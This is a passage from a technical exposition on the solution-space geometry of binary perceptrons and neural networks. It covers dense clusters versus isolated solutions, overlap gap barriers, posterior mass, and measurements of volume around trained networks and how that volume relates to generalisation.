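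The replica method is not a proof, because a formula for whole numbers of replicas is not guaranteed to stay correct near 0. The method also requires a guess about how similar the replicas are to one another. Baldassi and colleagues made the simplest guess, that all replicas of the same kind are equally similar, and still had to solve for 13 unknown quantities. The method does have a good record on this model, where it gave a capacity of 0.833, a value that was proved decades later.

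### Dense up to capacity, but perhaps in pieces

The calculation gave positive local entropy near d = 0 at every α below capacity. Near the centre of a dense cluster, local entropy is close to its maximum, so nearly every neighbour is a solution. The dense core shrinks as α grows and disappears at capacity.

Up to α ≈ 0.77, the local entropy rises steadily with distance until it matches the entropy of the typical solutions. Above 0.77 the curve starts to dip, and by 0.79 the calculation gives no valid result over a range of distances. Baldassi and colleagues suggested that the dense cores lie within one huge connected structure below 0.77, and that this structure breaks above 0.77 into separate pieces that are hard to find. In the teacher-student setting, the corresponding value is about 1.1.

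The break-up would explain why algorithms stop working slightly below 0.77, but the evidence for it is indirect, because the calculation becomes unreliable just where the break-up appears. Stojnic (2025), in *Rare dense solutions clusters in asymmetric binary perceptrons*, used a different technique, random duality theory, and found that the local entropy breaks down between 0.77 and 0.78. He says the best current algorithms work up to about 0.75 to 0.77. This agreement makes the threshold less likely to be an artefact of the replica method, but it doesn't show that the break-up causes the algorithms to fail. Nobody has directly observed the separate pieces in a large perceptron.

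### Large margins at the centre

The 2021 paper *Unveiling the structure of wide flat minima in neural networks* explains what dense clusters consist of, using the margin of a solution, which is how safely the solution gets its worst training example right. Each example has a value equal to the size of its weighted sum divided by √N, counted as positive if the sum has the correct sign and negative otherwise. The margin is the smallest of these values.

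With a million weights and 500,000 examples, as before, a solution with a margin of 0.4 puts every weighted sum at least 400 on the correct side of zero. Changing 1,000 weights at random typically shifts a sum by about 63, so an example at the margin goes wrong only if the shift is more than six times its typical size, which has a probability of about 1 in 7 billion. More than 99.99% of the settings at this distance from the solution therefore fit all 500,000 examples, whereas none at the same distance from the teacher did.

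Solutions with large margins are exponentially rare, but they are closer together than ordinary solutions. They are still isolated from other solutions with the same margin, and the solutions that fill the space between them have smaller margins. A dense region forms where the neighbourhoods of many large-margin solutions merge.

How far the dense region extends depends on the margin of the solution at its centre. At α = 0.5, where the largest possible margin is about 0.418, the replica calculation gives the following stages:

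- With zero margin, a typical solution is isolated.
- With a margin between 0 and about 0.03, it has a small ball of solutions around it, then an empty shell.
- Between about 0.03 and 0.04, the shell contains some solutions, but fewer than the ball inside it.
- Above about 0.04, the number of solutions keeps rising with distance, out to more than a quarter of the weights.

Even a tenth of the largest possible margin is enough to place a solution in an extended dense region. As α grows, the largest possible margin falls, and above α ≈ 0.73 even the solutions with the largest margin no longer reach the last stage. This is an easier way to estimate where the structure breaks up, and the result is only slightly below 0.77. The two values probably differ because the densest points are not exactly those with the largest margin. In experiments with 2,001 weights, an algorithm designed to seek dense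 regions found solutions whose local entropy was only slightly higher than that of typical maximum-margin solutions.

### What mathematicians have proved

Much of the rigorous work concerns the symmetric binary perceptron. A solution to this version must keep every weighted sum between −κ√N and κ√N, whatever the label. If w is a solution then so is −w, and this symmetry makes the number of solutions stay close to its average, so direct counting works. A smaller κ makes the problem harder. (In the ordinary perceptron, a larger required margin makes it harder.)

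Abbe, Li and Sly (2021), in *Binary perceptron*, proved that rare wide clusters exist in both versions when α is small. Such a cluster contains two solutions that differ in almost every weight, and changing one weight at a time can turn one into the other, with a solution at every step. They also constructed an algorithm that reaches the cluster in a number of steps proportional to N². They further proved that almost all solutions that meet a stricter margin than required belong to connected clusters whose width is a fixed fraction of N, which supports the margin explanation.

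A connected cluster need not be dense, though. Abbe and colleagues describe the widest clusters as "very wide but thin webs". Density requires large groups of solutions that are all close to one another, which is harder to prove. Baldassi, Della Vecchia and colleagues (2019), in *Clustering of solutions in the symmetric binary perceptron*, proved this only for pairs of solutions in the symmetric version, at small α, and one step relied on numerical optimisation. For larger groups they used the replica method, which at κ = 1 gave the same picture as before, with a break-up near α = 1.58 and a capacity of about 1.815.

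*On the Atypical Solutions of the Symmetric Binary Perceptron* (Barbier, El Alaoui and colleagues, 2023) derives the local entropy around the solutions with the strictest possible κ. The formula holds in the limit of small α and depends on an unproved assumption about how much the entropy varies between training sets. The local entropy rises steadily with distance if κ is above about 1.43 × √(α/ln(1/α)), and a shell containing no solutions appears if κ is below about 1.24 × √(α/ln(1/α)). For α = 0.01, these thresholds are roughly 0.067 and 0.058. Solutions exist at this α down to a κ of about 10⁻³⁰, so between about 0.058 and 10⁻³⁰ the problem can be solved, but an empty shell separates the strictest solutions from those farther away.

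For the ordinary perceptron with random labels, the proven results about algorithms are still weaker than the experimental ones. The best proven method fixes the weights one at a time and never revises them. Zhang and Li analyse a different method, which lets the weights take any value between −1 and +1, solves a linear optimisation problem, fixes the weights that end up at −1 or +1, and repeats with the rest.

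| Constraint density α | What happens | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.327 | The one-at-a-time method succeeds up to here | Proof |
| 0.60 | Repeated linear optimisation succeeds | Numerical evaluation of an exact formula |
| About 0.69 to 0.75 | The simple algorithms reach their limits | Experiments |
| About 0.73 or 0.77 | The dense structure breaks up | Replica calculations |
| 0.833 | Solutions run out | Proof |

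### The overlap gap property

In the symmetric perceptron, Abbe and colleagues proved that wide connected clusters exist at every α below capacity, including values at which no known efficient algorithm works. The existence of these clusters therefore can't fully explain when algorithms succeed. The overlap gap property explains more precisely when they fail.

A problem has the overlap gap property if any two of its good solutions are either close together or far apart, never in between. *Turing in the shadows of Nobel and Abel* (2025) contrasts this property with clustering, which was evidence that certain problems were hard but not proof. The overlap gap property rules out whole classes of algorithms.

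The proof applies to stable algorithms, whose output changes only slightly when the training data change slightly. Replacing one training set with an unrelated one in many small steps therefore moves the output in small steps too. If answers to unrelated training sets are far apart, and the gap also holds between solutions to different training sets along the way, the output must pass through distances from the first answer at which there are no solutions, so the algorithm must fail at some step.

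Gamarnik, Kızıldağ and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms and Barriers in the Symmetric Binary Perceptron Model*, used a version of this argument that considers groups of solutions instead of pairs. At small κ, they ruled out stable algorithms when α exceeds a constant times κ² log(1/κ). The best known algorithm works up to a constant times κ², so only a logarithmic factor separates the two thresholds. The barrier that Barbier and colleagues found from local entropy has the same form as this one, which suggests that both methods detect the same change in the solutions.

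An overlap gap is a much stronger condition than the isolation of typical solutions. Most solutions can be isolated while a few well-connected ones still lie at all the intermediate distances from one another. This seems to happen in the perceptron at low α, which is why *The Overlap Gap Property* (2021) treats the model as a curious case. An overlap gap also doesn't make a problem hard for every algorithm. Stojnic notes that a shortest-path problem has one even though fast algorithms solve it.

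*Algorithmic threshold for high-dimensional projection pursuit I* (2026) uses a branching version of the property to define a rare dense cluster precisely, as a densely branching tree of solutions. It links the existence of these trees to the success of algorithms whose output changes smoothly with the data. Barbier (2026), in *When low-loss paths make a binary neuron trainable*, instead counts long paths of solutions in the symmetric perceptron, where each solution is very close to the next. In this account, training is easy when such paths exist and no barrier separates them from a random starting point. Simple Monte Carlo methods, which make random local changes, can fail to move through regions that contain many solutions, so high local entropy alone may not make a region easy to reach.

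### Why algorithms miss the isolated solutions

At low α, where algorithms succeed, an overlap gap can't explain why they find the clusters rather than the far more numerous isolated solutions. In *Stable algorithms cannot reliably find isolated perceptron solutions*, Gong, Huang and colleagues (2026) proved, without using an overlap gap, that a stable algorithm finds an isolated solution in a large perceptron with probability at most about 84%. If the algorithm almost always finds some solution, it almost never finds an isolated one, even though almost all solutions are isolated.

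*Online Algorithms Cannot Find Isolated Perceptron Solutions* (Li and Schoenbach, November 2026) proves a stronger result for online algorithms, which include the one-at-a-time method. Suppose an algorithm has fixed all but the last few weights. Any two solutions that share those fixed weights are close together, so neither is isolated. At most one choice of the remaining weights can therefore give an isolated solution, and to find it the algorithm must set each of them correctly before seeing the inputs for the later ones. Li and Schoenbach show that the probability of this goes to zero as N grows, at every α.

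Linear optimisation uses all the data before it fixes any weight, and a small change in the data can cause a large change in its output. The result for online algorithms therefore doesn't cover it, and the result for stable algorithms may not either.

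## When the posterior misses the dense regions

Algorithms that solve the binary perceptron end up in its dense clusters because they rarely, if ever, reach the isolated solutions. An exact draw from the posterior can land on an isolated solution, and the chance that it lands in a dense cluster instead is the fraction of the posterior mass in those clusters.

### Far more isolated solutions than clustered ones

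The zero-temperature posterior weights all solutions equally, so a cluster's share of the posterior is its share of the solutions. Suppose a perceptron with 1,000 weights has e^300 isolated solutions and one dense cluster of e^100 solutions. The cluster is the largest group of neighbouring solutions, but the isolated solutions outnumber its members by a factor of e^200, or about 7 × 10⁸⁶, so a posterior draw will almost never come from it. Even a cluster of e^290 solutions would supply about one draw in 22,000.

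The real perceptron behaves the same way. Gong and Li show that, for random labels, the solutions with exponentially many others close by make up an exponentially small share of all solutions. Claim A therefore fails at every constraint density α at which solutions exist, and by a wider margin as the number of weights grows.

A shorter argument works when a teacher supplies the labels. Suppose the teacher's weights are drawn from the same uniform prior that the student uses. The posterior is then the distribution of the teacher's weights given the training data. The earlier calculation showed that the teacher almost certainly has no other solution close by, so a posterior draw almost certainly has none either.

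The teacher also has zero test error, so a solution can generalise perfectly without being in a wide region. Claim B can therefore only be about how well solutions in wide regions generalise on average. As long as exponentially many solutions fit the training data, the data cannot distinguish the teacher from the others.

### Why clustered solutions have a lower error

In the 2015 calculations by Baldassi and colleagues, solutions in dense clusters had a lower test error than typical solutions, and the average over all solutions had the lowest error. The calculated errors for the dense clusters closely matched those of solutions that a simple algorithm found in perceptrons with 10,001 weights.

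The overlap between two settings helps to explain this order. It is the fraction of weights on which they agree minus the fraction on which they differ, so two settings that agree on 75% of their weights have an overlap of 0.5. The earlier formula for a student's test error becomes arccos(r)/π, where r is the student's overlap with the teacher.

Suppose two posterior draws typically have an overlap of 0.5. Since the teacher has the same distribution as a draw, a draw's overlap with the teacher is also 0.5, which gives a test error of 33.3%. For the average over all solutions, Malatesta, Passalacqua and Zecchina (2026), in *On the robustness of noisy solutions in non-convex neural networks*, give the formula

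error of the average = arccos(r/√q) / π,

where q is the overlap between two draws. With r = q = 0.5, the error is 25%.

A clustered solution usually falls somewhere in between. If we choose a setting using only the training data, its expected overlap with the teacher equals its expected overlap with a posterior draw, again because the teacher and the draw have the same distribution. A clustered solution whose overlap with typical solutions is 0.6 would therefore have an error of 29.5%. Clustered solutions generalise better than isolated ones because they are nearer the middle of the whole set, and so closer to the isolated solutions than the isolated solutions are to one another.

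Being near the middle and having many close neighbours go together here, but they are different properties. The 2015 calculation selects the solution with the most others at a chosen distance. When that distance is small, the selected solution is in a dense core. As the distance increases, the selected solution's test error falls, then levels off once nearly all solutions are at that distance. The best single solution in this family is therefore the one close to the bulk of the solutions, rather than the one with the densest immediate surroundings, but its error is still higher than that of the average.

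The random walk through solutions of the multi-layer MNIST network showed a similar link. As the walk moved away from its starting point, the solutions around it became sparser and the test error rose.

### Why averaging isolated solutions helps

Take one new input and let p be the share of the posterior that predicts +1. If the model and the prior are correct, the true label is also +1 with probability p. The average predicts whichever label has more than half of the posterior, so its probability of error is

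min(p, 1 − p).

A single draw is wrong if it predicts +1 and the truth is −1, or the reverse. Given the training data, the draw and the truth are independent, so each of these cases has probability p(1 − p). The draw's probability of error is therefore

2p(1 − p).

| Share of the posterior that predicts +1 | Error of the average | Error of a single draw |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.7 | 30% | 42% |
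| 0.9 | 10% | 18% |
| 0.99 | 1% | 1.98% |

A draw from the posterior never does better than the average, but its error is never more than twice as high. These formulas don't involve the distance between solutions. Two isolated solutions with an overlap of 0.5 differ in a quarter of their weights, yet they agree on two thirds of new inputs. Because different solutions make many of their mistakes on different inputs, a majority vote removes some of those mistakes.

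Averaging each weight over the solutions gives a vector called the barycentre. For example, a weight that is +1 in 75% of the solutions and −1 in the rest has an average of 0.5. In a large perceptron, the barycentre makes the same predictions as the solutions' majority vote on almost all inputs. But it isn't a solution of the binary perceptron, because its weights are not +1 or −1. Rounding each weight to the nearer of the two gives a valid setting, but Malatesta and colleagues point out that this setting may make many training errors.

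The guarantee for averaging depends on the model and prior being correct. If 60% of the posterior gives the wrong answer on some input, the average is always wrong there, whereas a single draw is right 40% of the time. With a wrong prior, such inputs could be common enough for a single draw to do better overall.

### Allowing some training errors

At a positive temperature, settings that make a few training errors also have some posterior probability. An isolated solution has many such settings nearby, so one might expect a higher temperature to turn it into a wide region.

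Malatesta and colleagues tested this idea with replica calculations and found that it doesn't work if the loss counts errors. Isolated settings dominate the posterior at every positive temperature and every α above zero, where "isolated" now means that the settings close to a posterior draw together have negligible probability compared with the draw itself. This agrees with Horner's 1992 result from the dynamics of learning.

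The result also applies to ordinary posteriors for noisy data. If each label is wrong with probability 1/(1 + e^β), the likelihood of a setting is proportional to exp(−β × number of errors), which is the weight in the Gibbs posterior. At β = 3, that probability is 4.7%. So claim A can fail for a correct Bayesian model at its standard temperature.

Settings next to a posterior draw are far less probable than the draw itself. For example, in a perceptron with a million weights, 500,000 training examples, β = 1 and the matching label noise rate of 27%, changing one weight of a draw changes the predicted labels of about 320 training examples. About 230 of these predictions had been correct and about 85 wrong, so the change adds nearly 150 errors and multiplies the setting's probability by roughly e^−150. There are only a million such neighbours, or about e^14, so even their combined probability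 is far smaller than the draw's.

These examples are all very close to the decision boundary, where the weighted sum is zero. The error count changes by one when an example crosses that boundary, however small the movement. Removing the isolated settings requires a loss that treats examples near the boundary differently.

### Smoother penalties and rewards for margin

As in the definition of the margin, let s be an example's weighted sum divided by √N, positive if the prediction is correct. Instead of counting errors, the loss can add (−s)^γ for each misclassified example. If γ = 1, an example with s = −0.01 adds only 0.01, so a small change in the weights makes little difference to the loss.

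Malatesta and colleagues derive a general test for whether isolated settings will dominate. They blur the weight that the posterior gives to one example over a small distance y, then calculate a term that depends on how steeply the blurred weight changes near the boundary. Isolated settings dominate if this term grows without limit as y goes to zero. The term grows like 1/y for error counting, but for the penalty (−s)^γ it behaves like y^(2γ−1), which stays bounded if γ is above 1/2.

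The smoother penalty works only at positive temperatures. At zero temperature, all exact solutions have equal weight again, and most of them are isolated.

Rewarding margin avoids this problem. A correctly classified example gets weight s^γ and a misclassified one gets weight zero, so only exact solutions count, and those that barely classify some examples correctly lose weight. With γ = 2, an example at s = 0.01 contributes a factor of 0.0001, and one at s = 1 contributes a factor of 1. The term in the test now behaves like y^(γ−1), so isolated solutions stop dominating when γ is above 1.

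| Weight of a training example | Do isolated settings dominate at positive temperature? | Do they dominate at zero temperature? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 if correct, e^(−β) if wrong | Yes | Yes |
| 1 if correct, exp(−β(−s)^γ) if wrong, with γ > 1/2 | No | Yes |
| s^γ if correct, 0 if wrong, with γ > 1 | Not applicable | No |

A "no" in the table is weaker than claim A. It means that typical draws are no longer isolated, but they can still come from many separate clusters of modest size. Malatesta and colleagues note that with the smoother penalty this split into clusters may still occur below some finite temperature.

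The results also describe the limit of infinitely many weights. In a perceptron of finite size, isolated settings stop dominating at a high enough temperature. A rough argument by Malatesta and colleagues suggests that the β at which isolated settings start to dominate is proportional to √(ln N)/N^(1/4). Increasing the number of weights from a thousand to a million lowers this β by a factor of about four, so the range of temperatures where isolated settings don't dominate shrinks slowly.

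Work on sampling supports the distinction between the two kinds of loss. *Generative diffusion for perceptron problems* (2025) studied a method that gradually turns noise into a draw from a chosen distribution. For the binary perceptron, the method could never sample uniformly from the exact solutions, but it could sample from a distribution that is based on cross-entropy, a smooth loss, and allows some training errors. For the symmetric perceptron, Li and Schoenbach cite a proof by El Alaoui and Gamarnik that stable algorithms can't sample the solutions even approximately. So in large perceptrons, practical algorithms also seem unable to sample the distribution for which claim A fails.

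### What changes as the training set grows

When a teacher perceptron labels the examples, the number of exact solutions falls as examples accumulate, until only the teacher is left. Malatesta and colleagues divide this process into four stages, with boundaries at about α = 1.154, 1.249 and 1.492, where α is the number of examples per weight.

| Constraint density α | Exact solutions | Wide region | What algorithms can do |
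|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1.154 | Many isolated ones and fewer in a wide region | Contains exact solutions | Fit all the examples, but not identify the teacher |
| 1.154 to 1.249 | The teacher and other isolated solutions | Makes some training errors | Reach the wide region, but stable algorithms can't fit every example |
| 1.249 to 1.492 | Only the teacher | Makes some training errors | Reach the wide region, but stable algorithms can't find the teacher |
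| Above 1.492 | Only the teacher | May or may not surround the teacher | Find the teacher efficiently |

At 1.154, an overlap gap appears among the exact solutions, which stops stable algorithms from reaching them. The wide region remains, but its settings now make some training errors. The value 1.154 is an upper estimate, because the replica calculation relies on a simplification that gives impossible results in part of its range.

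At 1.249 examples per weight, the data become sufficient to determine the teacher. Baldassi and colleagues put this threshold at 1.245 in 2015, a difference of only four examples for a perceptron with 1,000 weights. Even so, an efficient search finds the teacher only above 1.492, a threshold the 2015 paper put at about 1.5.

Between 1.249 and 1.492, an exact draw from the zero-temperature posterior is always the teacher, which is isolated and has no test error. Every setting in the wide region has a higher test error than the teacher. Below 1.249, by contrast, solutions in the wide region generalise better than typical draws. Whether a wide region is the better choice therefore depends on how much data there is and whether anyone can produce an exact draw.

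Malatesta and colleagues calculated the test error in wide regions by considering small groups of low-error settings with a fixed overlap between them. Such a group can form only where the surrounding region contains more than one good setting. The test error was lowest at an intermediate overlap. With too little overlap, the settings did not share a region, and as the overlap approached 1, the group behaved like an isolated setting.

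At α = 1.3, they followed groups of three settings with an overlap of 0.98 as the temperature rose. The test error increased gradually, but over the range they examined it stayed below that of typical draws at the same temperature. At low temperatures, the formula gives a negative logarithm for the number of such groups, so those parts of the curve don't describe real settings. The positive-temperature results have some experimental support, since a message-passing algorithm found settings in this range of α that made some training errors and generalised well.

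### When a single wide setting predicts as well as the average

In some models, one parameter setting can match the posterior average, and that setting lies in a wide region. *Wide flat minima and optimal generalization in classifying high-dimensional Gaussian mixtures* (Baldassi, Malatesta and colleagues, 2020) studies a linear classifier with real-valued weights that has to separate two overlapping clouds of points. The clouds lie in opposite directions from the origin, along a line that the classifier isn't given.

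Suppose the clouds are equally common, with a variance of 1 in every direction, and there are 0.7 training examples per weight. Even the true line would misclassify 15.9% of new points because the clouds overlap. The lowest possible error given only the training data is 26.05%. We can reach it by multiplying each training input by its label of +1 or −1 and adding up the results, which gives the posterior average of the unknown direction. Minimising squared error with a very strong penalty on large weights leads to the same direction. A single draw from the posterior over directions has an error of about 34.0%.

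The study then measured local entropy by counting settings whose training error was no higher than a chosen limit. As the penalty grew stronger, the test error fell and the local entropy rose, so the best setting was in a wide, flat region. When only 20% of the points came from one of the clouds, the best possible error was 16.79%. Learning the classifier's threshold together with its weights never achieved this error, but choosing the threshold and penalty separately did. The better settings again had higher local entropy.

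This result clearly supports claim B but not claim A, because the best setting is an average rather than a typical draw. The model is also unusually simple. Its training loss is convex, so it has no separate valleys, and Baldassi and colleagues warn against assuming that the results carry over to non-convex models.

Aubin, Krzakala and colleagues (2020), in *Generalization error in high-dimensional perceptrons*, found a similar match for a perceptron with real-valued weights and a teacher. Logistic regression, which minimises cross-entropy, came extremely close to the best possible error when they tuned its penalty on large weights. Linear regression with the same kind of penalty never came close. They didn't measure flatness, but the geometry explains why a single setting can do so well. If two sets of real-valued weights classify every training example correctly, so does their average,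 because the average of two positive numbers is positive. The solutions therefore form one connected region with the barycentre inside it. In the binary perceptron, the average of two different solutions isn't a valid setting.

### Adding weights doesn't remove the isolated solutions

Isolated solutions may matter only in small models, since modern networks have far more weights than they need to fit their data. *Learning through atypical "phase transitions" in overparameterized neural networks* (Baldassi, Lauditi and colleagues, 2022) tested this by enlarging a model with binary weights while keeping the task fixed. A teacher labels each example using a short list of hidden numbers. The student sees a longer list of random features calculated from those numbers and learns one weight for each feature. Adding features gives the student more weights without changing the labels.

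With two examples per hidden number, exact solutions first appear when the student has about 0.96 weights per example, but wide regions appear only at about 1.10. Between these two values, exact solutions are isolated or belong to small clusters. Above 1.10, the wide regions grow as the model gets larger, but isolated solutions still exponentially outnumber the solutions in wide regions.

Baldassi and colleagues ran experiments with 20 weights per example. Simulated annealing, which lowers the temperature slowly to sample from the Gibbs posterior, found solutions with the same test error as typical isolated ones. It found solutions only when the model was small. Three algorithms that don't sample from the posterior found solutions with much lower test errors. One of them, which is designed to find dense regions, had a test error close to that of the posterior average in strongly overparameterised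 models.

Here again, wide regions and the posterior average give similar predictions, while posterior draws do worse. But in strongly overparameterised models, averaging only the exact solutions above a certain positive margin gave a lower error than averaging all of them equally. This can happen because the student has no access to the hidden numbers that determine the labels, so its model is wrong and the usual guarantee for averaging doesn't apply.

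### Conditions for claim A

Claim A compares the combined posterior mass of all wide regions with that of all narrow ones. If there are e^(NΣ) regions of one kind, each with posterior mass proportional to e^(Ns), their combined mass is proportional to e^(N(Σ+s)). For large N, almost every draw comes from the kind with the larger Σ + s. In the example with e^300 isolated solutions and a cluster of e^100, N is 1,000. The isolated solutions have Σ = 0.3 and s = 0, and the cluster has Σ = 0 and s = 0.1. Claim A fails in this example because Σ + s is 0.3 for the isolated solutions and only 0.1 for the cluster.

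The condition is easiest to satisfy when there are no narrow regions, as in models whose solutions form a single convex set. If narrow regions do exist, there must be few enough of them that the wide regions, which each have more mass, also have more mass in total. This fails in the binary perceptron when all exact solutions are equally probable, because completely isolated solutions then dominate. A smooth loss at positive temperature or a reward for margin at least removes that dominance.

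Another option is to give each setting a score that depends on its neighbours. In *On the role of synaptic stochasticity in training low-precision neural networks*, Baldassi, Gerace and colleagues (2017) did this by learning a probability for each binary weight instead of a fixed value. The loss measures how often random weights drawn with these probabilities classify the training examples correctly. Even a little randomness causes errors around an isolated solution, whereas many of the random settings in a dense cluster still fit. The paper analysed the Gibbs posterior for this loss at 0.55 examples per weight. When the probabilities were close enough to 0 or 1, rounding a typical draw to the more likely value of each weight led to a dense cluster. So claim A can hold for the same perceptron and data if the loss favours settings whose neighbours also fit.

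Multi-layer networks with real-valued weights usually have smooth losses, so they lack the jump that isolates settings in the binary perceptron. Their solutions also occupy some volume instead of being single points. These differences make claim A more plausible for such networks but don't establish it, because enough narrow valleys could still hold most of the posterior mass. Measuring the volume around one trained network gives s for that region, but not Σ, the number of regions like it.

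## Measuring the volume around trained networks

Nobody can count the solutions of a large network with real-valued weights, but we can start from one set of trained weights and measure how far the low-loss region around it extends. Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, did this with a simple method that later studies have adapted:

1. Pick a random direction in parameter space.
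2. Move away from the trained weights in a straight line until the training loss passes a threshold (they used 0.1), and record the distance r.
3. Repeat for many directions (they used 3,000) and average rⁿ, where n is the number of weights.
4. Multiply by the volume of an n-dimensional ball of radius 1.

With two weights, this is the area formula πr² averaged over directions. The method only covers weight settings that a straight line from the trained weights can reach without crossing the threshold. These settings form a region called a star domain.

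### Rare long directions

Raising each distance to the power n makes the average extremely hard to estimate. With 1,000 weights, a direction that reaches twice as far as usual contributes 2^1,000 (about 10^301) times as much. Even if only one direction in 10^100 reached that far, such directions would supply nearly all of the volume, and a sample of 3,000 would almost certainly include none of them.

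Scherlis and Belrose calculated the size of the error for an ellipsoid, a ball stretched by different amounts along different axes. Suppose half of its axes have a half-width of 1 and the rest have a half-width of 10. The volume depends on the geometric mean of the half-widths, which is 3.16. But a random direction typically has components along all the axes, and the narrow ones limit the distance to the boundary to about 1.41. With a million weights, a typical estimate of the volume is therefore too small by a factor of about 10^350,000.

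Sampling more directions barely helps, because nearly all of them give a similar underestimate. But the estimate's expected value equals the true volume of the star domain, so by Markov's inequality the chance that it is more than 10^m times too large is at most 1 in 10^m. The method therefore gives a very safe lower bound. If two unbiased versions of the method disagree by many orders of magnitude, the larger estimate is almost certainly more accurate.

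### Importance sampling, a Gaussian measure and a limit on behaviour

This gave Scherlis and Belrose an easy way to compare methods for choosing directions. Their importance sampling favours directions in which changing the weights has little effect on the network, then divides each result by a factor that corrects for this bias. For an ellipsoid, a perfect choice of sampling distribution would make every sampled direction give the exact volume. In large networks, they find the insensitive directions from a running average of each weight's squared gradient, which the Adam optimiser already stores.

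This raised the estimates by more than extra random directions plausibly could have. But it is hard to predict which method will work well. On a network with 4,810 weights, importance sampling based on each weight's own curvature worked well, but using the full Hessian was hardly better than no importance sampling. Scherlis and Belrose found this surprising and could only guess at the reason.

They also replaced ordinary volume with prior volume, which is probability under the Gaussian distribution that the starting weights are drawn from. Weights that never affect the output can therefore no longer make the volume infinite.

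Finally, they limited the change in the network's predictions instead of the change in its loss. A parameter setting belongs to the neighbourhood if the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the trained network's predictions and the setting's is below 0.01 nats. Changing a forecast from 50% to 57% produces a divergence of about that size. This limit needs no labels and gives a more compact region, which is easier to measure. However, it excludes settings that fit the training data equally well but make different predictions, so the measured region is narrower than the low-loss regions in claims A and B.

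### One in 10^360,000,000

Pythia 31M is a small language model with about 31 million weights. Scherlis and Belrose estimate that random starting weights would land in the neighbourhood of the trained model with a probability of about

1 in 10^(3.6 × 10⁸),

which is 1 in a number with 360 million zeros. They compare this to guessing a particular atom in the observable universe correctly 4.5 million times in a row.

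The negative logarithm of the estimated volume works out to about 12 decimal digits, or 39 bits, per weight. By the bits-back argument, describing the network would take about 1.2 billion bits. Storing every weight as an ordinary 32-bit number takes about 1 billion, so at this estimate the bits-back code saves no space. The true volume could be far larger, which would make the description shorter.

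The figure covers a single neighbourhood of parameter space. It leaves out every other setting that computes the same function, such as those with reordered hidden units, and different functions that predict text equally well, so it isn't the chance of finding a good language model by luck. It is mainly useful for comparing networks with the same architecture. For example, the estimated volume around Pythia 31M fell throughout training as the model improved, which shows that a smaller volume can accompany better predictions.

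### Networks trained to fail on new data

To test whether volume is related to generalisation, Huang and colleagues trained networks to generalise badly. They trained a ResNet-18 on SVHN house numbers with an extra term in the loss that rewarded wrong answers on a separate set of images. This "poisoned" network classified all the training images correctly but only 28.2% of the test images. A network trained without poisoning, but with the same architecture, starting weights and other settings, classified 97.1% of the test images correctly.

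The region around the normal network was larger in volume by at least 10,000 orders of magnitude. In a network with 270,000 weights, about the size of the ResNet-18 that Huang and colleagues used on CIFAR-10, a region only 9% wider in every direction has that much more volume.

When they varied the strength of the poisoning, volume fell along with test accuracy. They also plotted the decision boundaries for the swiss roll, a toy problem in which two classes of points form a spiral. The poisoned network's boundary ran right next to the training points and left some of them in small isolated regions, so a slight change in the weights would misclassify them.

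Scherlis and Belrose repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 using a ConvNeXt, a type of convolutional network, with 3.4 million weights. The poisoned network again ended training with the smaller volume, with or without importance sampling. This held even when they measured behaviour only on the clean training images, where the two networks' outputs are indistinguishable. For much of training, however, the poisoned network had the larger volume. Its volume fell below the normal network's at around 30,000 steps, when the loss on the poisoning images and the loss on a separate set of validation images also diverged sharply.

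Fan and colleagues found the same effect when they added mislabelled images to subsets of MNIST and CIFAR-10. Adding only about 3% noticeably shrank the region, except in some CIFAR-10 runs.

These results agree with claim B, but poisoned networks generalise worse than normal ones and have also had to fit extra examples. Fitting extra examples might shrink the region even if their labels were correct.

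### Networks trained on more correct data

Fan and colleagues tested this by training networks on increasing amounts of correctly labelled data, then measuring the volume around all of them using only the loss on a small training set. A network trained on all 60,000 MNIST images also fits any 60 of them, so we can compare it with a network trained on those 60 alone.

Most of the experiments used a loss threshold of 0.1 and 500 random directions per measurement. Fan and colleagues scaled the changes to each layer by the size of its weights, which makes the measurement less sensitive to rescaling.

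When volume was measured with the 60-image loss, the networks trained on only 60 images had the largest volumes, but their test accuracy averaged 67.5%. The networks trained on all 60,000 images had much smaller volumes and reached 97.7%. CIFAR-10 gave the same pattern, with test accuracies of 19.7% for the small-data networks and 52.8% for the full-data networks. On both data sets, the distance to the threshold was greater along every random direction from the small-data networks than along any from the full-data networks, so a few unusual directions can't explain the difference in volume.

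The pattern held as Fan and colleagues enlarged the training set used to measure volume. At every size, the networks trained on exactly that set had the largest volume. Networks trained on more data had smaller volumes, while those trained on less usually no longer had a low loss on it, so their volume dropped to zero.

The volume around each network, measured on the network's own training set, followed a power law. The largest distance found in any sampled direction was roughly proportional to D^a, where D is the number of training examples and a is negative. This held from about 60 to 60,000 examples.

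| Data and network | Exponent a | Loss of radius when data increase tenfold | Test accuracy with 0.1% of the data | Test accuracy with all the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | −0.18 | 34% | 67.5% | 97.7% |
| MNIST, convolutional | −0.09 | 18% | 70.5% | 99.1% |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | −0.34 | 54% | 19.7% | 52.8% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | −0.23 | 42% | 23.0% | 75.5% |

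The fully connected MNIST network has about 235,000 weights, so a 34% shorter radius means a volume about 43,000 orders of magnitude smaller. On both data sets, the convolutional network generalises better and its radius shrinks less. Fan and colleagues suggest that when a network suits the task, its loss on the small data set already resembles its loss on all possible data, so adding examples changes the loss less.

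### Swiss roll and modular arithmetic

The pattern did not always hold for the swiss roll or for modular arithmetic, in which a network learns to calculate with remainders after division by 97. With small training sets, the results resembled those for images. With larger sets, the networks trained on a given set sometimes had smaller volumes than networks trained on more data, and no power law appeared.

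In these cases the larger regions generalise better, as claim B predicts, but training doesn't find them. Fan and colleagues point out that there may be so many smaller regions that their total volume is greater. They also note that changing the random seed affected the volumes about as much as changing the amount of data did, so the reversal may be weak.

### Evidence for claim A and against claim B

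The image results count against claim B, because among networks that all fit the same 60 images, those in the smaller regions make far better predictions. The results are consistent with claim A, because training finds networks in the larger regions. The small size of the other regions could explain why training on 60 images never produces a network with 97.7% accuracy.

But this supports claim A less than it first appears to, because the experiment doesn't measure how many regions of each size there are. And since gradient descent found all of these networks, the results don't show where posterior draws would land.

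The case against claim B is also limited, because the networks trained on 60,000 images owe their accuracy to information that isn't in the 60 images. They resemble the binary perceptron's teacher, which is isolated but makes no errors. Someone with only 60 images couldn't tell these good small regions from the bad ones, and the poisoning experiments suggest that there are many bad ones. The results refute the claim that a larger region always generalises better, but they don't show whether size helps predict generalisation when all the networks have learned from the same data.

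### How the networks were produced

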